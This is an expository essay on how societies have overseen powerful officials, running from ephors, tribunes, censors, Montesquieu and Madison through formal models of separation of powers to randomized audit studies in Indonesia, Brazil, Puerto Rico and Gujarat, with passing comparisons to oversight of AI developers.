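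By the third century BC, rich plebeian families had joined the patricians in government, and their sons often held the tribunate early in a political career. The Senate's leaders could then use the office for themselves, because they needed only one willing tribune to veto the other nine. If each of the ten independently had a one-in-ten chance of being willing, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The same rule made the tribunes good at protecting a mistreated citizen, who needed only one of them to take his side, but much less reliable as a means of reform.

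In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to redistribute public land, and a fellow tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. Gracchus had the assembly vote Octavius out of office, which was unprecedented, and then sought a second term. A group of senators and their followers clubbed him to death despite his sacred status. A century later the emperor Augustus, who as a patrician could not be a tribune, took the tribunes' powers without the office and kept them for life.

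Carthage, Rome's rival in North Africa, had a court of 104 judges, whom Aristotle compared to the ephors. He preferred the judges because they were chosen for merit, while the ephors were "any chance persons". Most historians think this court was the same body as Carthage's supreme council of a hundred, which was chosen by boards of five that filled their own vacancies. According to the Roman historian Justin, one family had come to dominate the army, so Carthage picked a hundred judges from its senate to examine generals returning from war, so that generals commanding armies overseas would remember that they had to face a court at home.

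The judges themselves later became a problem. According to the Roman historian Livy, by 196 BC they served for life and acted together, so anyone who offended one made enemies of them all. Hannibal, who had become a chief magistrate after losing his war with Rome, summoned a finance official to explain his conduct. The official ignored him because he was about to join the judges. Hannibal then got a law passed that made the judges stand for election every year and barred them from serving two years in a row. He also investigated embezzlement of public revenue. The men who lost money as a result denounced him to Rome, and he fled the following year.

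China's imperial governments had a permanent agency, the Censorate, to oversee officials. Its officers investigated and impeached other officials, and in some periods they also had a duty to criticise the emperor. Rulers often chose junior men because they had less to lose and more to gain from exposing powerful officials. In 106 BC Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty sent out inspectors with a salary grade of 600 bushels of grain to watch governors graded at 2,000. The inspectors checked the governors against a list of six kinds of misconduct, a written standard that the ephors lacked. By the end of the dynasty, some inspectors had armies and ruled the regions they were supposed to inspect.

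The emperor appointed the censors and could dismiss or punish them. He had good reason to listen when they reported a governor for theft, because the governor was stealing from him too. It was far more dangerous for a censor to accuse someone the emperor trusted. In 1624, under the Ming dynasty, a senior censor named Yang Lian accused Wei Zhongxian, a eunuch who dominated the court, of twenty-four crimes. The emperor rebuked Yang, and the next year Wei's agents arrested Yang and tortured him to death. Wei fell from power only after that emperor died in 1627.

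| Overseers | Who chose them | From which group | For how long | With what power | Answerable to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spartan ephors | Probably the citizens | All citizens | One year, almost certainly once | Fine, arrest and remove officials; prosecute kings | Probably the next board |
| Roman tribunes | Plebeian assembly | Plebeians, later mostly rich ones | One year | Veto, propose laws, prosecute | Fellow tribunes' vetoes; courts after leaving office |
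| Carthage's 104 | Boards of five | Senators | Life, until Hannibal's reform | Try generals and officials | Nobody, in practice, before the reform |
| Ming censors | Emperor | Career officials | As long as the emperor wished | Investigate, impeach, criticise the emperor | Emperor |

### Machiavelli on tribunes and accusation

Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official who lost his post when the Medici returned to power in 1512, admired Rome's solution. In the *Discourses on Livy*, he advises anyone who founds a republic to assume that people will act wickedly whenever they have the chance. While Rome's exiled kings were alive, he writes, the nobles treated the plebeians well for fear that they would side with the kings. When the last king died, the nobles began to abuse the plebeians, so Rome needed the tribunes to give the nobles something else to fear.

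Machiavelli argues that the quarrels between nobles and plebeians produced the laws that kept Rome free, with few exiles and very little bloodshed over some three hundred years. He is answering the many writers who thought the quarrels had weakened Rome.

Machiavelli asks whether the nobles or the people should guard a republic's liberty. Sparta and Venice trusted the nobles, and they stayed free longer than Rome, which trusted the people. But he argues that the nobles want to dominate, while the people mostly want not to be dominated. The people are also less able to seize power, so they have more reason to stop anyone else from seizing it. He also presents the opposing case, that once the plebeians had tribunes, they demanded one consulship, then both, then every other office, and in the end followed any man who would attack the nobles. He sides with Rome mainly because he thinks a republic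 may have to expand, which requires a large, armed and therefore restless people. He concedes that the Spartan model might be better for a small state that could stay out of wars.

Machiavelli also wanted the guardians of liberty to be able to accuse powerful citizens in public. His example is Coriolanus, a noble who proposed to withhold grain from the plebeians until they gave up their tribunes. An angry crowd would have killed him as he left the Senate if the tribunes had not summoned him to stand trial. Machiavelli argues that a killing would have provoked his friends to take revenge and split the city into factions, whereas a lawful trial gave the people's anger an outlet. He does not dwell on the rest of the story, probably legend, in which Coriolanus goes into exile and returns leading an enemy army.

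Machiavelli recommends making accusation easy and punishing slander severely. An accuser has to give particulars and produce witnesses before a court, but a slanderer can spread his story in the squares and arcades without proving anything. When Manlius Capitolinus told the plebeians that the nobles had stolen a public treasure, the dictator ordered him to say who had it. Manlius could not answer and went to prison. In Florence, a commander who failed to capture Lucca could never clear himself of the rumour that he had taken a bribe, because the city had no proper procedure for hearing the charge.

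He adds that there must be many judges. He thought Florence's court of eight was too small to try a powerful man, because a few judges will do what the few want. By that standard, there were too few ephors to serve as judges. The case of Sphodrias also fits his argument, since even thirty-odd judges were too few.

### A tribunate chosen by lot

The American political theorist John McCormick takes up this argument in *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011). He thinks elections favour the rich and well known and give other citizens too little control over those who win. He proposes a new US body of fifty-one citizens, drawn by lot to serve for one year. The draw would exclude the richest tenth of households and people who have held important political office. Each year the members could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. They could also call one national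 referendum and begin impeachment proceedings against one official from each branch of government.

The proposal would correct several faults of the older boards. Choosing members by lot would stop rich families from using the tribunate as a step in their sons' careers. To prevent a veto, a briber would have to win over twenty-six people he could not identify before the draw, instead of three ephors or one tribune. Salaries would partly answer Aristotle's worry about overseers who were poor. The annual limits would keep the body from taking over the government, as Cleomenes accused the ephors of doing.

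Excluding the wealthy has drawn the most criticism, because it denies some citizens a political right based on what they own. McCormick answers that the rich would keep all their other ways of influencing government, and that they tend to end up holding the offices that are open to everyone. The wealth cutoff would still be crude, since it could admit a highly paid corporate lawyer with large debts and exclude a retired farmer with valuable land.

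A difference in wealth doesn't make someone a rival either. Many people of modest means voted for the president whose orders they would review, and some would be as reluctant to embarrass him as any member of his party. Those who don't follow politics, like Aristotle's farmers, might have little interest in the work. Members who did want to do it well would have a year to learn how the government operates, and they would depend on staff and experts to tell them which of its thousands of decisions deserved attention. Lay panels on AI would have the same problem. McCormick can reply that the members would only have to judge laws, not write them, just as jurors judge evidence they did not collect.

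Officials could also use the limits on the body's power to evade it. A government that expected a veto could pass two objectionable laws in the same year and be sure of keeping one. Because the members would never face an election, voters could not punish or reward them for their vetoes.

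## How do separation of powers and independent review differ from audit?

Auditors usually judge an act after it has happened. The separation of powers works more like a Roman tribune's veto, because many of one body's acts cannot take effect without another's consent.

In the example of the town buying gravel, an auditor might expose the purchasing officer next spring, after his cousin has spent the money. A clerk who must countersign the payment can refuse it before the money is paid. But the clerk has to decide before anyone has seen the road, and he can block an honest contract as easily as a corrupt one. Blocking an honest contract would leave the town with potholes all winter.

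### Montesquieu's England

The classic account of the separation of powers is the French judge Montesquieu's description of the English constitution in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Book XI, chapter 6. He divided government into making laws, carrying out public decisions, and judging crimes and disputes. He argued that a man or assembly that both made and carried out the laws could pass tyrannical laws in order to enforce them tyrannically. A judge who also made the laws would have arbitrary power over people's lives, and one who also commanded the executive's force could become an oppressor.

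Each body could still abuse its own share of power, so Montesquieu also gave them some power over one another. He distinguished the power to decide something from the power to prevent it, and gave the Roman tribunes as an example of the second. The English king could reject laws but not write them. The legislature had a house of nobles and a house of elected representatives, and each could reject what the other proposed. The legislature also voted taxes and renewed the army one year at a time, because a king with permanent money and troops would no longer need its consent. This balance preserved something of the older mixed constitution, in which one ruler, the few and the many share power. *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022) credits that idea mainly to Aristotle.

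Montesquieu also allowed for audit. The legislature could examine how ministers had carried out its laws and punish them, but it had no such power over the king. He thought this made England better than Sparta, whose ephors he wrongly believed gave no account of their conduct.

Three bodies that can block one another might do nothing at all. Montesquieu replied that events would force them to act together, but he gave no reason to expect them to act in time. Power in England was also less divided than he described, because the king's ministers sat in Parliament and used jobs and pensions to manage its members.

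### Why Madison did not trust paper boundaries

Opponents of the proposed United States constitution complained that it mixed powers Montesquieu had wanted kept separate. The president could veto bills, for example, and the Senate would try impeachments. Madison answered in *Federalist* 47 (1788) that Montesquieu had objected only to the same people holding the whole power of two branches. He reviewed the state constitutions and found that none kept the branches completely apart.

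In Federalist No. 48, James Madison argued that some mixing of the branches' powers was necessary because written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", do not enforce themselves. Virginia's constitution declared its branches separate, yet Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, complained that the legislature had decided disputes that belonged in court and had become used to directing the executive.

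Pennsylvania had tried an audit, in which voters elected a Council of Censors every seven years to check whether the government had kept to the constitution. The first council met in 1783 and 1784 and found many violations, including laws passed without the required public notice and breaches of the right to trial by jury. But *Federalist* 50 points out that some of the council's leading members had held office during the years under review, and that the council had split into two hostile parties. The legislature carried on much as before. *Federalist* 50 argues that legislators who badly want something now will not give it up for fear of criticism years later.

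In *Federalist* 51, Madison proposed giving the people in each branch "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. The means include the veto and a salary that the other branches cannot cut. The motive comes from tying an official's ambition to the powers of his office. A senator has little to offer his voters if presidents don't need his consent, so self-interest should lead him to defend the Senate's powers. Both conditions are necessary, because an official with no motive to resist would leave a veto unused, and one who had the motive but no veto could only complain. Proposals to divide authority over AI developers depend on the same two conditions.

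Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he defended splitting it into two houses and giving the president a veto. He still regarded elections as the main control on government and called these devices "auxiliary precautions".

### A model with a mayor and a council

The economists Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini formally model a version of this argument in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997). They accept that elections are the main way to discipline officials but argue that elections are not enough. Separating powers helps only if it gives two bodies opposed interests and still requires them to agree.

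For example, suppose a mayor can take up to 100 from public funds, another term is worth 40 to him, and voters remove him if he takes more than a set limit. If the limit is 50, he will take 100 and leave, because taking 50 and staying is worth only 90 to him. Staying is worth as much as leaving only if the limit is at least 60, so elections alone cannot keep his takings below 60.

Suppose instead that a mayor and a council share the office, that each values another term at 20, and that either can draw on the funds without the other's approval. If voters keep the limit at 60, or 30 each, the mayor can take his 30 and stay, which is worth 50, or take the 70 that the council leaves and lose his job. He takes the 70, and the council has the same incentive. Voters have to raise the limit to 80 before both choose to stay. Economists call this a common pool problem. An official who takes all he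 can now risks only his own job, worth 20, whereas the single mayor risked the whole 40.

In the version that helps voters, the mayor sets the total that officials may take and the council then divides it. The council will keep everything for itself, so if the mayor sets the total at 100, he gets nothing and loses a job worth 20. He therefore sets it at zero. The council would like more but cannot raise the total. This works without making either of them more honest, because the mayor has no reason to steal for the council's benefit. *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances* (Forteza and Pereyra, 2017) uses the same order of decisions and also assumes that each body dislikes the other's takings.

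The result holds only if the council cannot promise the mayor a share. If the two can make a binding deal, they can take 100 and split it, and voters have to allow 60 again.

| Arrangement | Least that voters must let officials take |
|---|---|
| One mayor | 60 |
| Mayor and council, each able to draw alone | 80 |
| Mayor sets the total, council divides it | 0 |
| The same, with a binding side deal | 60 |

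Persson, Roland and Tabellini, in *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, warn about both the common pool problem and collusion. They also think separate bodies can reveal information. If the mayor claims gravel has become more expensive, a council that knows the price and would be hurt by the lie can contradict him.

Reducing officials' takings to zero makes them cheap to bribe, as Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) show in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* In their model, a rich lobby can pay a well-controlled president a modest sum to cut the taxes that fund transfers to the poor. A president who can already enrich himself costs more to bribe, so poor voters may prefer to leave him unchecked. In the model in *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 2000), presidential systems leave politicians fewer rents than parliamentary ones but spend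 less on public goods and more on powerful minorities.

### Parties as the real rivals

Madison assumed that an official's ambition would lead him to defend his branch. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, two American law professors, argued in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006) that it leads him to defend his party instead. A senator usually owes his nomination to his party, and he gains more when his party's president succeeds than when the Senate wins a quarrel with the White House. Pildes repeated the case in a 2007 lecture. NYU Law Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarises it as a claim that the main competition in government is between parties, not branches. The presidency and Congress check each other hard when different parties hold them, but much of the rivalry disappears when one party holds both, even though the constitution has not changed.

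In the model, a shared party makes the side deal possible. The council may have no reason to pay the mayor once it has the money, but their party can find him another job and will remember if the council cheats him.

The evidence mostly supports the objection. *Separation of Powers and the Size of Government in the U.S. States* (De Magalhães and Ferrero, 2012) studied states whose governors can strike individual items from the budget. In its model, a governor cuts spending on districts that did not vote for him, so a legislature run by the other party gains less from raising taxes. As the model predicts, the paper found that taxes jump at the point where the governor's party gains control of the legislature. This suggests that the governor's veto restrains a legislature less when his party controls it, though higher taxes do not prove that anyone abused power.

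*Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (Dutta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring private gain. India draws its election districts without regard to the boundaries of its local administrative blocks, so some blocks fall under one state legislator and others under several, who all try to influence the same local official. Comparing villages on either side of a boundary, Dutta, Ghosh and colleagues found 3 per cent more new firms and 5 per cent higher employment where several legislators shared a block. These gains were concentrated where the legislators came from rival parties. Winning candidates also gained less wealth, compared with the runners-up, in constituencies with more shared blocks. The researchers call their evidence on checks and balances suggestive. Shared areas did better on average, even though several politicians with influence over one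 official could have created a common-pool problem, with each demanding his own bribe.

Evidence is mixed on whether Congress investigates the executive more under divided government. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that highly publicised investigations were about as common when one party held both branches as when it did not. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz later counted a wider range of investigations from 1953 to 2006 and found more of them, and longer ones, under divided government. The parties had also moved further apart since the years Mayhew studied, and *Why the Center Does Not Hold* (Pildes, 2011) describes a degree of partisan conflict that the country had not seen since the late nineteenth century.

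Defenders of Madison reply that legislators ought to protect their institution whoever is president. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) calls it a breakdown when members of Congress resist only presidents of the other party. The law blog Balkinization (2006) quotes a newspaper column calling for members "committed to Congress as an institution". That standard is reasonable, but Madison wanted a system that did not depend on legislators meeting it. Wald (2007), a retired federal appeals judge, doubted that Congress was still cohesive enough to stand up to an overbearing president even if it wanted to.

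Members of a president's own party sometimes stop him. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt tried to add as many as six justices to the Supreme Court, which had struck down several of his programmes. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, yet it voted 70 to 20 to send his bill back to committee. Many Democratic senators had enough support from their own voters to keep their seats without Roosevelt's help.

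The best reply to Levinson and Pildes accepts most of their argument but adds that parties, which supply the motive to resist, get the means from separate branches. An opposition party that wins the House of Representatives can refuse funding and summon officials, while an opposition in a parliament normally has to wait until it can bring down the government. Separate elections make this possible but do not guarantee it. Robinson and Torvik, in *Endogenous Presidentialism*, argue that presidential systems do not necessarily have more checks than parliamentary ones, partly because presidents have more power over their own coalitions than prime ministers do. The legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum argues, in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, that the voting system also matters because it affects how many parties there are and who wins.

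Levinson and Pildes discuss giving the minority party rights of its own. Germany already does this by letting a quarter of the members of its lower house force a committee of inquiry. The majority can still outvote the minority on the report, but it cannot prevent the investigation.

### The price of needing consent

Suppose a good proposal has a 90 per cent chance of passing any one body and a bad one has a 50 per cent chance. If three bodies must agree and decide independently, the good proposal passes about 73 per cent of the time and the bad one about 12 per cent. The two extra vetoes therefore stop most of the bad proposals that one body would pass, but also some good ones. If a single party controls all three bodies and they always vote alike, the bad proposal's chance returns to 50 per cent.

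Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay causes. A town can wait a month for gravel, but in a flood or a banking crisis, delay may do more damage than a bad decision. A veto also protects whatever already exists, including abuses that a new law would end.

Citizens who lose patience may remove the check. Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress in 1992, saying that it and the courts were blocking national reconstruction. In a poll, 71 per cent of people supported the closure. His intelligence chief later bribed judges and legislators and recorded many of the payments on video. In Venezuela in 1999, 72 per cent of voters approved a constitution that gave President Hugo Chávez more power over legislation. Forteza and Pereyra find the same pattern under presidents of the left and the right, and argue that voters accept some corruption to get reforms they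 think necessary.

Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023), in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, tested this in a laboratory. An executive proposed a reform and a legislature opposed it. Participants could keep the legislature's veto, which blocked the reform, or give the executive special powers, which let the reform through but cost them something in corruption. If a wrong policy costs a voter *a*, corruption costs him *r*, and the reform is beneficial with probability *q*, he gains from special powers when

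a(2q − 1) > r.

With *a* at 100 and *r* at 20, the reform has to be more than 60 per cent likely to be beneficial. Participants gave up the check more often when there was deadlock, as the researchers expected. But they also did so when the reform was probably harmful, and even when an unbiased legislature's opposition showed that it was. The researchers had asked them in each case whether there was deadlock, which may have drawn attention to it. They point out that real presidents stress deadlock much more forcefully.

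### Checkers who are meant to be neutral

Courts, audit offices and ombudsmen are supposed to have no stake in the outcome. Governments try to keep them neutral with long terms and protected pay, so that reviewers have little to hope for or fear from the people they review.

Courts have the strongest powers of these bodies. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills. A court can therefore stop an act while it is under way. But judges have to wait for someone with a right to sue, and, as Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* 78, they depend on others to enforce their rulings.

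In many countries, politicians also choose the judges, and judges who have the last word on the limits of every branch hold considerable power themselves. Bowie, in *The Separation-Of-Powers Counterrevolution*, calls the American version of this arrangement "juristocratic" and says the country turned towards it after the Civil War.

National audit offices examine public spending and usually report to the legislature. The Comptroller and Auditor General heads Britain's office for a single ten-year term and can be removed only if both houses of Parliament ask the monarch to do so. As auditor, he reports on money that departments have spent, but he is also comptroller, and money cannot leave the main government account without his approval. This gives him a limited power of consent. He may not question the merits of a policy, which keeps him out of party disputes. Even if a policy is bad, he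 can report only on how well the department carried it out.

An auditor who needs documents may depend on politicians to get them. In 2002 the head of the United States audit office sued Vice President Cheney for records of whom his energy task force had met. A federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, noting that no committee of Congress had subpoenaed the records, and the office did not appeal.

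Ombudsmen take complaints from people whom an agency has treated badly. Sweden's parliament created the first modern one in 1809. Complaining to an ombudsman is cheap, and ombudsmen can look into rudeness or delay that breaks no law, but in most countries they can only recommend a remedy. In 2008 the British ombudsman found that regulators had failed the customers of Equitable Life, an insurer that had nearly collapsed, and recommended compensation. The government at the time rejected some of her findings. Its successor accepted them in 2010 and put the customers' losses at £4.3 billion, but set aside only about £1.5 billion, saying it could not afford more.

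Taiwan has made monitoring a branch of government. Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Chinese republic, feared that a legislature with the power to impeach would use it to control the executive, so he wanted to give that power to a separate body, as imperial China had done with its censors. Under the constitution of 1947, this body, the Control Yuan, can investigate and impeach officials, and it includes the national audit office. At least two members must propose an impeachment, and at least nine others must review it. A disciplinary court, not the Control Yuan, then decides the penalty.

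Unlike the imperial censors, whom the ruler could dismiss at will, members of Taiwan's Control Yuan serve six-year terms, and the legislature must approve the president's nominees. These rules make it harder for a president to fill the body with friends, but they also let the opposition shut it down. When the members' terms ended in early 2005, the opposition majority in the legislature refused to vote on President Chen Shui-bian's nominees. The Control Yuan had no members for three and a half years and could not impeach anyone.

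### Neutral checkers and rivals

A neutral checker has nothing to gain from lying, so his findings are more believable than a rival's, especially when he clears someone. But an auditor with a secure salary also gains nothing from working extra hours to check invoices, and he may prefer to avoid a fight with a minister. A rival will do the extra work because he gains from exposing wrongdoing, but he will look only for what hurts the other side, and he may oppose a good decision because his opponents made it.

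Rivals and neutral offices also fail in different circumstances. Rivals stop checking each other when they become allies, and everyone can see this after an election. A smaller budget or a more agreeable director can weaken a neutral office while its reports look the same as before.

Britain combines audit with scrutiny led by a political opponent of the government. The Comptroller and Auditor General, a neutral expert, finds waste and reports it to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. An opposition member chairs the committee and leads its questioning of the officials responsible.

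In South Africa, the combination met more resistance. In 2014 the Public Protector, an ombudsman with a seven-year term that cannot be renewed, reported that the state had paid for a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure and other improvements at President Jacob Zuma's private home. She told him to repay a reasonable part of the cost. The National Assembly, where Zuma's party held a majority, resolved that he owed nothing. Two opposition parties took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled unanimously in 2016 that the Public Protector's remedies were binding unless a court set them aside, and that the Assembly had failed in its duty to hold the president to account. Zuma repaid 7.8 million rand that September, two and a half years after the report, and stayed in office until his own party forced him out in 2018.

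## What does the evidence say about when audits restrain abuse?

Historical records describe many officials whom an audit caught or missed, but they rarely show what those officials would have done without one. Economists have tried to find out by studying places where a lottery or a routine timetable determined who was audited and when.

### Raising the chance of an audit

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800 for the work, more than its usual annual budget. A local team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4 per cent of these projects. Before construction began, the organisers told 283 randomly chosen villages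 that the agency would certainly audit their project and that its auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug holes in each finished road to see how much material it contained. They also asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, then compared the road's estimated cost with the village's accounts. Some sand always blows off the truck, so Olken built four short test roads to measure losses without theft.

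About 28 per cent of the spending on the roads was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with about 19 per cent in villages that expected one. The estimated reduction ranges from 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and Olken settles on about 8, though the smallest estimates could be due to chance. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself, because Olken's engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that had already had an interim audit did no better than those still waiting for one.

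Raising the probability of an audit from 4 to 100 per cent reduced missing spending by less than a third, a small fall given that the expected penalty would have risen twenty-five-fold if every audit led to punishment. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly faulty paperwork, such as missing receipts or purchases without proper tenders, which did not prove theft. Village officials were also rarely prosecuted. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that a guaranteed audit would reduce missing spending to about 6 per cent. This suggests that audits work better when a penalty is near, although he did not assign the elections at random.

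The auditors did not check who got jobs, and the officials seem to have taken advantage of this. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in others. Only about 30 per cent of all households had such work. Olken thinks favouritism probably replaced some of the theft, but accepts that officials who expected an audit may have wanted workers they could trust.

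The experiment also tested something close to Aristotle's audit by ordinary citizens. In some villages the organisers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the team had to account for its spending. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but the total amount missing hardly changed. The share of wages that went missing fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while theft of materials, which accounted for most of the losses, did not fall.

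Villagers seem to have known more about corruption in materials than about stolen wages, so ignorance is not a good explanation. A worker who exposes the theft of his wages may get them back, but one who exposes missing gravel shares the benefit with about 2,500 neighbours.

In other villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. The forms reduced theft only where schools distributed them. Elsewhere, village leaders could steer the forms to their supporters.

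### Publicity and punishment

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each one, examining how it had used federal money. The audit office then sent its report to prosecutors and the local council, and gave a summary to the press.

Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run for a second term in 2004. The lottery had sent auditors to some before the election and to others after it. On average, mayors audited before the election did only slightly worse than those audited after it, and the difference could be due to chance. But where auditors had found two violations involving corruption, such as rigged purchasing or inflated invoices, an audit before the election cut the mayor's chance of winning by 7 percentage points,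 from about 41 per cent. With three, the drop was almost 14 points.

Local radio strengthened the effect. In a municipality with one station, a report of two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a report that found no corruption raised it by 17. An honest mayor could therefore gain from an audit, as Rhinon did at Athens.

The audits were timed at random, but corrupt mayors and radio stations were not randomly distributed across towns. Ferraz and Finan found similar results after adjusting for differences in education, population and political competition. However, their study measures how people voted, and an official who loses an election may be replaced by someone who steals at least as much.

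Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) examined theft itself in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*. Because the lottery sometimes picked the same municipality again, they could compare places already audited with places facing their first audit. The sample contained 2,241 audits of 1,949 municipalities, so 292 were repeat visits (Varella, 2020, *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*). A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and raised the likelihood of subsequent legal action by 20 per cent.

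The Brazilian figure is not directly comparable with the larger one from Java, because Olken measured what officials did when they knew an audit was coming, while Avis and colleagues measured the effect that remained after the auditors had left and another visit was uncertain. The 2018 version of *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* attributes most of the reduction to mayors' fear of consequences other than losing an election. This conclusion depends on a model of how mayors make decisions, because the lottery assigned audits, not penalties.

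Puerto Rico's government has routinely audited its municipalities and published the results since the 1950s (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes 2009, *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?*). *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe 2016) found considerably less corruption where the audit came in time for an election. But later audits of the same municipalities found no lasting improvement, even though their mayors had won re-election more often. The researchers conclude that voters had chosen mayors who respond to an audit but remain corruptible. An audit can therefore restrain an official temporarily without replacing him with a more honest one, and the restraint may end when he no longer expects a report before the next election.

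Audits may also affect places the auditors do not visit. In Puerto Rico, municipalities had about 30 per cent more reported corruption when two-thirds of their neighbours had undergone a timely audit. If audits push corruption into neighbouring towns, or if mayors learn from them how much others get away with, comparing audited towns with their neighbours will exaggerate the benefit.

### Who pays the auditor?

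The auditors in Java, Brazil and Puerto Rico worked for governments, but many businesses choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to remove this incentive in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India.

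Since 1996 the state's High Court had required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest: an audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for filing false reports.

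These rules did not prevent a market in favourable reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but factories reported paying 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not act on them, but the court refused.

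The researchers worked with the regulator on a trial involving 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

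Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. If the factories had been keeping their smoke just under the limit, the colleges would have found the same cluster. The difference suggests that auditors invented readings, and they had good reason to choose ones that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

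Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the trial cannot explain the result.

The factories also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many of them remained above the limit.

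Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Better information changed factories' behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

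The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the readings were genuine because these factories had long records of violations. The audits also had limited reach in practice, since roughly three in ten factories submitted none in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change this.

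The trial cannot show which part of the new rules mattered most, because every factory under them received all the changes at once. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher pay without improving his work if nobody checked it. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. If auditors had been assigned at the old price, their fees would not have covered the cost of the measurements. It would therefore be risky to copy only one part, such as the pooled pay that some writers propose for evaluators of AI developers.

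Reported pollution at factories under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other factories, when auditors began to earn bonuses for accuracy. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but the researchers have to assume that nothing else changed at the same time.

The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they were checking. They estimate costs of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

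### Would a rival do better?

None of these studies compares a rival auditor with a neutral one. The Gujarat auditors were not rivals of the factories, and Brazil hired its auditors through a competitive examination. The results support making auditors independent of the people they audit, but they don't show that auditors should also be rivals.

A case from Brazil shows how a political rival can use a neutral auditor's findings. In Viçosa, a small town in Alagoas, auditors found extensive corruption. The mayor's challenger printed their findings in pamphlets and displayed them on a large screen in the town centre. The challenger won by 200 votes, and the mayor blamed the audit office for the loss. Ferraz and Finan quote this case from a newspaper, and their estimates do not separate the opposition's role in spreading the news from radio's.

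Researchers could test rival auditors with a design like the one in Gujarat. They could randomly assign each town an auditor from the mayor's party, an auditor from the opposition or a neutral official, and then have another team repeat some of the audits. The repeat audits would expose both hidden and invented offences, so researchers could measure how much harder rivals look and how often they make false charges. Without such a test, the case for rival auditors rests on theory, historical cases and indirect evidence, such as the comparison of Indian villages whose legislators came from different parties.

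### When the checker depends on the company

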